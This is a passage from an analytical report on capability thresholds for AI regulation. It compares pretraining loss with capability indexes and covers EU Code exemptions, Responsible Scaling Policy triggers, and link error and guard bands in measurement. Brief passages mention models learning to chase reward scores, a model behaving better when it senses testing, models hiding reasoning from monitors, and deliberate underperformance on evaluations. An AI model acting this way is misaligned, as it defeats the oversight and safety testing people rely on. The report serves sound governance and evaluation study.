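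Even one company's loss figures may not all be in the same unit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its chart for the change. The chart shows GPT-4 at about 0.91 and GPT-4o at 0.904, which looks like almost no progress in 14 months. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.859 in the old unit, a much larger improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

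### A weaker model stopped, a stronger one allowed

Kaplan's main objection would remain even if every laboratory used the same data and the same unit. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures. The last two columns below apply two hypothetical limits, one stopping any model with a loss below 0.88 and the other stopping any model with an AECI score above 145.

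| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Loss limit of 0.88 | AECI limit of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The two limits give opposite results for o3 and GPT-4.5. No rescaling would resolve this, because the two measures rank the models in opposite order. Neither limit existed when OpenAI released the models, so this example is retrospective and does not show that a safety decision went wrong.

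The difference comes from RL. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pretrained models, but they are up to 22 AECI points apart. Likewise, Anthropic's two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

This is decisive against a limit based on loss alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, since he acknowledges that loss leaves out later training and asks for "other measurements" too. GPT-4.5's low loss is still informative, because the model was a stronger starting point for RL than the models behind o1 and o3, and a developer who gave it the same RL training might have ended up with a stronger model. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

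Data on existing models can partly show how much a loss limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of open-weight models on common texts and compared it with their ECI scores. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he used code, web text or a mixture, which suggests that the choice of data matters less for a trend like this than for a single value.

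If the same share applied to the best models overall, whose ECI scores have been rising by 14 points a year, their scores would still rise by about 7 points a year under a strict loss limit. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but he isn't sure the result transfers to closed models. With pretraining capped, companies would also put more effort into RL, which could make progress under the cap faster than it has been so far.

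### Gaming the loss and shifting to RL

Kaplan also argues that a developer could worsen its loss with almost no downside. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data differ from what the model has seen. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wants a lower ECI score, however, has to make its product worse or misreport the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

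Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite if the test text contains a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A developer could evade a limit with a subtler version. Suppose it trains its model to give a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a token that accounts for one in a thousand tokens in the test text. Each occurrence contributes 46 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.046. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.736, above a limit of 0.70.

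An auditor who looked at individual tokens would find this trick quickly. Cases are harder to judge when a company has an ordinary reason for what it does. Companies change tokenizers for efficiency, for example, and a new tokenizer that produces 10% fewer tokens raises the loss from 0.70 to 0.78. Some companies may also stop training models to predict one token at a time. Larsen and colleagues doubt that it will always be clear what counts as gaming.

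Companies can also game index scores. A company that tests its own models can choose a setting with less reasoning, which lowers the score (by 4.4 ECI points for Claude Sonnet 4.5) without harming the product. Kaplan's argument therefore works best when someone else runs the tests or checks the settings. Davidmanheim, however, argues in the comments on his own post that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

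Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies under a cap could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply far more RL, or even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it would not count toward the limit. He thinks this route could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards, and a flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want.

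As evidence, he gives misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but four models from one company are weak evidence for a policy. None of them combines weak pretraining with extra RL, the case that worries Kaplan. He also reports that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good score may partly be due to behaving better when observed.

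OpenAI, however, found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. Whether they will improve as fast as the models they monitor is an open question, and it matters more to this part of the dispute than the choice of scale.

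### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the general capability of finished models (using an index such as the ECI), their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how far people remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. Companies would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, to leave time for safety tests.

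The two positions are closer than the debate suggests, since Pachocki also wants more than one measurement. Both sides also doubt that training compute is enough. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and considers loss a much better guide to capability than total compute. A rule that limited models based only on the $10^{26}$ figure in California's law would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

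Using several measures requires a rule for combining them, which Kaplan's list does not include. With the limits in the table above, a rule that stops a model if it crosses either limit would stop both o3 and GPT-4.5, while a rule that requires crossing both would stop neither. The "either" rule is more cautious for severe risks, but a false alarm from any one measure is enough to stop a model.

### The index as a shared limit

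The AECI and the public ECI use the same method, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, but a limit on one may not be equivalent to the same limit on the other. The table compares the AECI scores that Kaplan published in December with Epoch AI's ECI scores from September.

| Model | AECI | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 127 | 128.8 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130.0 | 0 |
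| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 132.9 | 134.3 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 | 141.8 | −1.3 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | 162.5 | +7.4 |

Both indexes rank the eight models in the same order, so a threshold defined by comparison with any one of them would give the same result on either scale. The scores agree to within two points up to o3 and then diverge. A shared limit of 165 would cover Fable 5 on the AECI but not on the ECI, and the AECI score is about four points above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model. The 7.4-point difference equals about six months of progress on the public index. A gap remained in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI (after Epoch AI changed its method) and 179.4 on the AECI.

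This comparison works only with scores calculated around the same time, because refitting the index changes them. Using o3's score from Epoch AI's early fit would increase o3's difference from 1.9 points to 4.7. Smaller changes are common. For example, Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in one table and 153.1 in another.

Shared anchors cannot prevent the disagreement, because they fix only the scale's zero and unit. Every other model's position depends on the benchmarks, which differ between the two indexes. Suppose both indexes fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a new model leads GPT-5 by half the distance between the anchors on one set of benchmarks and by the whole distance on the other, it correctly scores 160 on one index and 170 on the other.

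A conversion formula would not solve the problem for long. The straight line that best fits the first seven models in the table converts Fable 5's ECI score of 162.5 to an AECI score of 164.9, five points below its actual AECI score. A regulator who had fixed the formula before Fable 5's release would have underestimated the kind of model the limit was meant for.

The reason for the larger gap at the frontier is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks may emphasize skills that its own newer models are particularly good at. Differences in test settings could also contribute, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public one. Fable 5.2 is three AECI points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 against 176.4), so a limit of 178 would stop only Anthropic's model. Different test settings could produce a lead that small, so such a limit might penalize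 a company for testing its own models more thoroughly.

### A shared test set

Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for measuring the loss of every frontier company's models. Using the same dataset would correct for differences in data, and measuring loss per character would correct for differences in tokenization. The third party would need access to models straight after pretraining, and would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it. A shared index would need similar access, a common set of benchmarks and agreed test settings, and its operator would have to replace benchmarks as they saturated. Loss is therefore easier to make comparable across companies, though it is a weaker measure of what a finished model can do.

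A temporary limit might not need a shared dataset. Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Each company could apply this limit to its own best model, using its own data and tokenizer, so no one would have to compare OpenAI's 0.761 with Anthropic's 0.237. But such a freeze would keep the leading company ahead, which the others may not accept.

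Overall, they think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as some other ways of slowing AI development. They expect an outside adjudicator to notice egregious gaming and companies to improve the standard over time. The limit misses progress after pretraining, which they think makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless it crowds out better rules. They take this gap seriously because they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

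Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended and quickly return to something close to the earlier trend. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. A cap on the ECI or the AECI would have the same weakness, because it too would restrict the models companies build but not the methods they discover.

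## Rules that exempt a model no more capable than an earlier one

Companies that cannot agree on a shared limit can still compare each new model with a reference model, an earlier one that they have already judged safe. Some rules give a new model lighter scrutiny if it is no more capable than the reference model. This saves developers from repeating expensive tests on small models and minor updates. Whether a model qualifies can depend on how the rule combines benchmarks, how the developer tests both models, and whether the reference model changes over time.

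### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU has such an exemption in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. An earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" under three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
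- The company knows enough about the model. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must also be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The benchmarks should be light-weight but at least state of the art. The Code does not mention a composite score, and because every score must meet the condition, a low score on one benchmark cannot make up for a high score on another.

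The comparison applies to one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can therefore be exempt for one risk and not for another, and nothing in the wording requires the same reference model for both. An exempt model still needs a risk assessment and a report that justifies the exemption, but several duties fall away:

- Independent evaluators do not have to test the model for that risk.
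- The company does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The company does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model is exempt for every risk the company has identified. It must still update the report if something undermines its safety case.
- The company does not have to publish a summary of the report.

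The exemption removes the outside tests that would be most likely to show it was a mistake, so the rule relies heavily on the benchmark comparison.

### How much margin?

The Code lets companies ignore a negligible margin of error and minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. But it requires them to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. The Code gives no number for any of these.

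A rule that checks each benchmark separately has to allow for some error. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, so that on each benchmark it is equally likely to score higher or lower by chance. With three independent benchmarks, it would avoid scoring higher on any of them only one time in eight, and with ten, about one time in a thousand. If the rule ignores leads of up to two standard errors, the same model passes all ten benchmarks 79% of the time. However, with three benchmarks, a model that is truly better by one standard error on each would then pass all three 60% of the time.

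Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite problem by making unequal models look equal. Under the logistic formula, a model with an ECI score of 165 has an expected score of 98.4% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 175 has an expected score of 99.8%. A test with 100 questions cannot reliably detect that difference, even though ten ECI points equal more than eight months of progress at the frontier. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such a test, but only if the company recognizes that it is saturated.

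### Better on two benchmarks, worse on one

A hypothetical company wants to exempt a new model from outside testing for cyber risks. It tests the new model with its latest tools and compares the results with a reference model's scores from a year earlier. It later reruns the reference model with the same tools and amount of computation it used for the new model.

| Benchmark | Reference model, original test | New model | Reference model, new test |
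|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| Attacking a network | 70% | 61% | 75% |
| Average | 60.0% | 58.7% | 66.3% |

The next table applies three possible rules for exempting the new model.

| Rule for an exemption | Compared with the original test | Compared with the new test |
|---|---|---|
| No higher on any benchmark | Not exempt | Exempt |
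| Average no higher | Exempt | Exempt |
| Average at least 2 points lower | Not exempt | Exempt |

Against the original scores, the new model's weakness in attacking networks outweighs its two small leads when the scores are averaged. The margin reverses that result because the new model's average is only 1.3 points lower. The result also depends on the weights. If the first two benchmarks count for 40% each and the third for 20%, the new model leads 58.2 to 58.0.

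The benchmark-by-benchmark rule needs no weights, anchors or common unit, so no choice of scale can change its result. It also suits risks where one missing skill holds attackers back. If attackers already know how to move through a network but cannot write exploits, a model that writes better exploits may be more dangerous even if its average score is lower. But almost any new model will beat an old one on some benchmark, so a strict version of the rule would rarely exempt any.

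Under the EU Code, the company could still argue that leads of 2 and 3 points are minor. The leads could also be noise, because with 200 tasks per benchmark, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,800 tasks per benchmark, which is a lot for a light-weight test. The exemption would therefore depend on the company's judgment as well as on the scores.

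### Testing the reference model again

Retesting the reference model makes the new model exempt under all three rules, although neither model has changed. It also makes the comparison fairer, because the original comparison gave only the new model the latest tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for both models and comparing them at similar stages of development.

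Differences in test conditions can change which model appears more capable. Extended reasoning raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI score by 4.4 points, so a hypothetical new model that scores two points higher when neither model uses it would score 2.4 points lower if only Sonnet 4.5 used it. A company could therefore obtain an exemption by testing the reference model under better conditions than its new model.

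In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. But these techniques can greatly affect scores. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time. If old scores come from single attempts and new ones from the best of four, a new model can score much higher than an equally capable old one.

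The European Commission's Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods, including suitable tools and computation, to bring out a model's full abilities. Companies must also follow the Code's evaluation rules when they run benchmarks to compare a model with the reference model. But the Code does not specify whether an old result for the reference model remains valid once better methods exist. A reference model from before July 2025 will often need a new test, because its original evaluations did not have to meet the Code's standards.

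Retesting the reference model can also undermine the reason for trusting it. In the example, its average rises from 60% to 66.3%. If the company judged the model safe because it could score no higher than 60%, the company has to reconsider that judgment before using 66.3% as the limit for a new model. A fair comparison shows only that the new model is weaker than the old one, not that either is safe.

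If the reference model loses its safe status, the Code gives the company six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the new model's assessment that it skipped. The new model could keep its exemption during that time, so a flaw in the reference model's assessment could continue to affect scrutiny of the new model.

A model can also score low for reasons other than low capability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may refuse to answer dangerous questions or deliberately underperform. If a company trains its new model to refuse more biology questions, the model could score below the reference model even if it is more capable in biology, and anyone who removed the refusals would have the more capable model. The Forum distinguishes between a new model that is less capable than one judged safe without safeguards and a new model that is about as capable as one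 that is safe only with them. In the second case, the developer has to use similar safeguards on the new model.

Benchmarks can miss new kinds of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer may need its own assessment even if it scores lower than the reference model on existing tests. The Code's conditions on new risk scenarios and known differences between the models address this, but they rely on the company to notice the new ability.

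### When companies reassess their own models

Anthropic once had a numerical rule for when a new model needed a full assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) required one for any model "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. A model met this description if it showed at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out its abilities had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the official responsible for the policy could still order it.

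Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain, even if the improvement came from better algorithms. Compute has a true zero, so "four times as much" means the same in any unit. But Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted combination of datasets, so the result would still depend on the choice of datasets and weights. Anthropic described the method as an open research question.

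The six-month limit accounted for improvements that Anthropic could not yet measure. It applied to existing models as well as new ones, so an old model could need another assessment because people had found better ways to use it.

The rules have since become less specific, and they now determine when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks between its regular risk reports.

| Version | Reference models | Trigger |
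|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of other improvements |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models in the latest risk report | "Significantly more capable" |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | "Significantly more capable" |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic decides whether a publicly released model meets the description. For models it uses only internally, the comparison concerns risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2, 2026.

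Under the current rule, wrongly exempting a public model only delays its analysis, because Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all public models every three to six months. Under version 2.2, a similar mistake could have left a model without a comprehensive assessment until a later model or the six-month limit triggered one.

Such comparisons are common elsewhere in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum discusses them in connection with several companies' safety frameworks, including Google's and OpenAI's. It considers them usually sufficient for models below the frontier and leaves the choice of method to each developer.

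### Small steps that add up

A rule can exempt a series of small improvements that would need scrutiny if they came all at once. Suppose a company exempts any model that scores no more than one ECI point above a reference model, and each of its next twelve models scores one point higher than the last. If each exempt model becomes the reference for the next, all twelve are exempt. The last is twelve points above the original reference model, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the frontier. If the reference model stays the same, only the first of the twelve is exempt.

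If a rule allows an increase of $\varepsilon$ at each step, scores can rise by a total of $n\varepsilon$ over $n$ models with a moving reference, but by no more than $\varepsilon$ with a fixed one. A rule that requires each new model to score clearly lower than the last prevents this drift, apart from measurement errors.

The EU Code does not expressly stop an exempt model from becoming the next reference model. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, and a company could argue that an exempt model has done so because it has completed everything the Code required of it. But the Code describes such a model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which suggests that it has not completed it. The Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose supports this stricter reading. The possibility of drift under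 the Code is inferred from its text, and drift has not been observed.

Anthropic's version 2.2 handled the problem better because it compared each new model with the last one that was fully assessed. If each model had twice the effective compute of the previous one, the first would be exempt, but the second would reach the fourfold limit and need an assessment. If the policy had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none would have reached that limit, and the sixth would have had 64 times the original effective compute. The six-month limit would still have triggered an assessment if the models came out slowly.

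Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes drift somewhat easier in version 3.4 than it did in version 3.1. Suppose "significantly" means five index points, the latest risk report covers a model at 160, and Anthropic then releases models at 163 and 166. Version 3.1 requires an analysis of the last model because it is six points above the one in the report. Under version 3.4, it needs no analysis if Anthropic has already published one for the model at 163, which is only three points lower. This is less worrying than a chain of exempt models under the EU Code, since the intermediate model has been publicly analyzed, though perhaps more briefly than it would be in a risk report.

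Anthropic has also used a fixed reference model. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because the promise compares every later model with Opus 4.5, small capability gains cannot add up unnoticed. However, if testers rerun Opus 4.5 each year with better tools, its score can rise, and so can the level that a new model must exceed.

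One part of the EU Code deliberately uses a moving reference. Companies do not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the comparison has to cover the relevant abilities. Open-weight models lag further behind in cyber than in general capability, so a company that relied on a general score could remove its protections two to three months too early, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

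## Reporting rules that keep the scale from deciding

A company that checks a new model against a limit or a reference model must make choices that most rules leave open, such as which version of an old model to use and which fit of an index the limit refers to. If it makes these choices after seeing the scores, two honest analysts can reach opposite results from the same data. Index makers and rule drafters can prevent this by making and publishing the choices in advance. They can borrow most of the methods from education researchers, who have compared students across changing tests for decades, and from metrology, the science of measurement.

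### Names, dates and frozen fits

The easiest rule to follow is to give each anchor's exact version and reasoning setting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set "GPT-5 (medium)" at 150. The current Epoch AI methodology page lists only "GPT-5" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", although two models were released under the second name and confusing them can move a frontier score by almost five points. Nicknames add to the confusion. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures, lists the October 2024 model as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but Anthropic released it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

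A report should also give the date each score was fitted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By October 23, 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian method, Epoch AI had it at 166. The model's score would have crossed a limit of 165 between those two reports.

In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, people bet on which five-point range the year's best score will fall into. If Epoch AI revises its method, the person who settles the bets uses the latest official scores, but may adjust them if their meaning has changed. That discretion is sensible for a bet, but in a safety rule it would leave the decision to someone who already knows which result each adjustment would produce.

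A company can stop new results for other models from moving a model's score by freezing the fit. Before testing a new model, it archives the data, the code and the list of benchmarks. It then holds every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and estimates only the new model's capability. At set intervals, for example once a year, it refits the index, rescores the old models on the new fit and converts the limit to the new scale. Converting the limit is the hard part, but school testing has well-developed methods for it.

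### Converting a limit to a new fit

PIRLS is an international study of children's reading that repeats every five years with partly new questions. Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier, in *PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology*, explain how its statisticians put the 2021 results on the existing scale. They estimated the properties of the paper questions from 2016 and 2021 together, which gave the 2016 students slightly different scores from the published ones. They then looked for the linear conversion that would give the re-estimated 2016 scores the published average and spread, and applied it to the 2021 students. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the published scores, and $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ those of the re-estimated ones, the conversion is

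$$\text{score} = A + B \times \text{score}^*, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^*}, \qquad A = \mu - B\mu^*$$

The same formula works for an AI index, with old models in place of the 2016 students. The next table applies it to six models that appear in both Epoch AI's early fit and its September 2026 fit, with $B$ = 0.991 and $A$ = −0.46.

| Model | Early fit | September fit | September, converted | Left over |
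|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 126.2 | 124.6 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133.6 | 134.3 | 132.6 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.6 | 138.9 | +4.0 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | 145.3 | +1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | 145.1 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 145.8 | 144.0 | −2.2 |

A limit of 140 on the early fit becomes 141.7 on the September fit. The last column shows the changes that no linear conversion can remove. Their standard deviation, 2.0 points, is a rough estimate of the link error for a single model, and it falls to 1.0 without Kimi K2. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and some of these changes may reflect new test results instead of the refit. But the size is plausible, since Bogaart and colleagues report that the Bayesian update alone moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

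### Two kinds of link error

Common-item equating, another way to connect two tests, uses questions that appear in both. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* describes a design in which each round shares 60% of its questions with the next. In TIMSS, a sister study of mathematics and science, this design gave the 2007 and 2011 rounds 126 mathematics questions in common for older students. Statisticians estimate each shared question's difficulty in both rounds, then shift the new scale so that the average difficulty of the shared questions is the same in both.

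Individual questions still disagree about how large the shift should be. If their estimates have a standard deviation of $s$ and there are $n$ independent questions, the link error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Ten shared benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4.7 points would give a link error of 1.5 points, while 126 would reduce it to 0.4. Public indexes such as the ECI have only a few dozen benchmarks, so their makers cannot replace many at once without making the link error too large.

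PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, used a link error of this kind until 2012. Since 2015 it has used the amount by which countries' averages differ between the old and new calibrations, much like the last column of the table. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, found that the new measure does not generalize the old one, because the two reflect different uncertainties. In an AI index, adding shared benchmarks reduces the error in a shift that applies to every model, but a particular model can still move relative to the others. An index maker who publishes a link error therefore has to specify which kind it is.

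Link error arises only when scores from different rounds are compared, so a company that sets a limit and scores a model on the same frozen fit can leave it out.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a policy sets a limit of 170 on last year's fit and requires extra safeguards if there is more than a 20% chance that a model is above it. A new model scores 168 with a standard error of 2. If the error is normally distributed, the chance is

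$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{170-168}{2}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1) = 16\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model needs no extra safeguards.

However, the company scored the model on this year's fit, and converting the result to last year's scale adds a link error of 1.5. Independent errors combine as squares, so the total error is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, and the chance becomes

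$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{170-168}{2.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.8) = 21\%$$

Now the safeguards apply, although neither the model nor its score has changed. The 21% is the right figure here, because the 16% leaves out the link error in the conversion. More test runs would shrink only the standard error of 2. Even if they eliminated it, the link error would leave a 9% chance.

Extra uncertainty moves the chance that a model is above the limit toward 50%, whether its score is above or below the limit. For a model at 172, the same link error lowers the chance of being above 170 from 84% to 79%. A rule that restricts a model only when that chance is at least 80% would then no longer restrict this one. Link error therefore makes a rule more lenient if it requires a high chance of exceeding the limit, and stricter if it is precautionary and restricts models even at a low chance.

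The figures in this example are realistic. Epoch AI once gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If that interval covers 90%, as Epoch AI's intervals usually do, it implies a standard error of about 2.1. The interval extends much further above the score than below it, so the normal formula would understate the chance of a high value. With a Bayesian fit, the index maker can skip the formula and calculate the share of draws in which the model is above the limit.

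The same count works when the limit is uncertain, for instance because it depends on a reference model. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

### Guard bands

The 20% rule can also be written as a score. A normally distributed error exceeds 0.84 standard deviations 20% of the time, so with a total error of 2.5, the safeguards apply from a score of $170 - 0.84 \times 2.5 = 167.9$. The 2.1 points between this trigger and the limit are a guard band.

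Engineers use guard bands to decide whether a product meets a specification despite measurement error. The standard guide is JCGM 106, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, which an international committee of metrology organizations published in 2012. The inspector starts with the specification limit, works out the measurement uncertainty, chooses an acceptable risk of a wrong decision, and moves the trigger far enough from the limit to keep the risk at that level.

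The trigger can sit above or below the limit, depending on which mistake is worse. In an example from JCGM 106, police measure speeds with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. This margin, called a guard band, protects the driver, but for a dangerous capability it should protect the public, so the trigger belongs below the limit.

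A wider guard band misses fewer dangerous models but stops more harmless ones. The table shows the trade-off for a limit of 170 and a total error of 2.5.

| Trigger | Misses a model truly at 172 | Stops a model truly at 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (no guard band) | 21% | 12% |
| 167.9 (20% risk) | 5% | 36% |
| 165.9 (5% risk) | 1% | 67% |

At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the narrower band triggers the safeguards about eight weeks earlier and the wider one about fifteen weeks earlier. A drafter who sees these figures can choose between the bands openly. Without a stated guard band, each company chooses its own margin, perhaps after seeing the score.

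### Choosing before the scores arrive

Break dates and benchmark lists leave even more room for choice. The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the break date. A policy could fix the comparison in advance, such as by always comparing the latest 12 months with the 24 months before them and requiring at least three frontier models in the later period. The three-model minimum would have ruled out the ratio of 4.28, which was based on a single model after the break.

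A rule can also determine in advance which benchmarks are used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a capability scale similar to the ECI to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Before fitting the scale, Zhu set two conditions for the benchmarks that link older and newer models. Each had to have at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and the scores of later models had to have a standard deviation of at least 0.10, to exclude saturated tests. Ten benchmarks met both conditions.

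Zhu then fitted those ten linking benchmarks alone, held their difficulties and slopes fixed, and estimated everything else against them. This method, called fixed-parameter equating, prevents a new benchmark with few results from distorting the scale, but any flaw in the linking benchmarks carries over to every score.

Zhu could test nine of the linking benchmarks for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, and six showed signs of it. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). But it lowered the annual rate of price decline by 0.40 and 0.51 in logarithms under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Zhu's main estimate of the whole rate is 0.51, or a fall of about 40% a year. An index maker who checks only whether the ranking is stable could therefore miss an error large enough to change whether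 a level or trend threshold is crossed.

Zhu also reports results for all six combinations of the three error treatments and the two sets of linking benchmarks. The estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, and two of the six intervals include zero. A safety assessment could do the same. Three break dates, two benchmark lists and two reasoning settings would give twelve results. Before testing the model, the company would choose which of the twelve to base its decision on, and afterward it would publish how many cross the limit. If three did, readers would know that the decision depends on the method. This would not mean a 25% probability, since the results share most of their data and some choices are more reasonable than others.

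### Limits stated as test results

Some limits need no conversion. A slope ratio is one, as long as the policy fixes the break date, and an expected benchmark result is another. According to the OECD, a student's position on the PISA scale indicates how likely the student is to answer any given question correctly. The logistic formula behind the ECI does the same for AI models. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 170 has an expected score of

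$$\sigma\big(0.1 \times (170-165)\big) = 62\%$$

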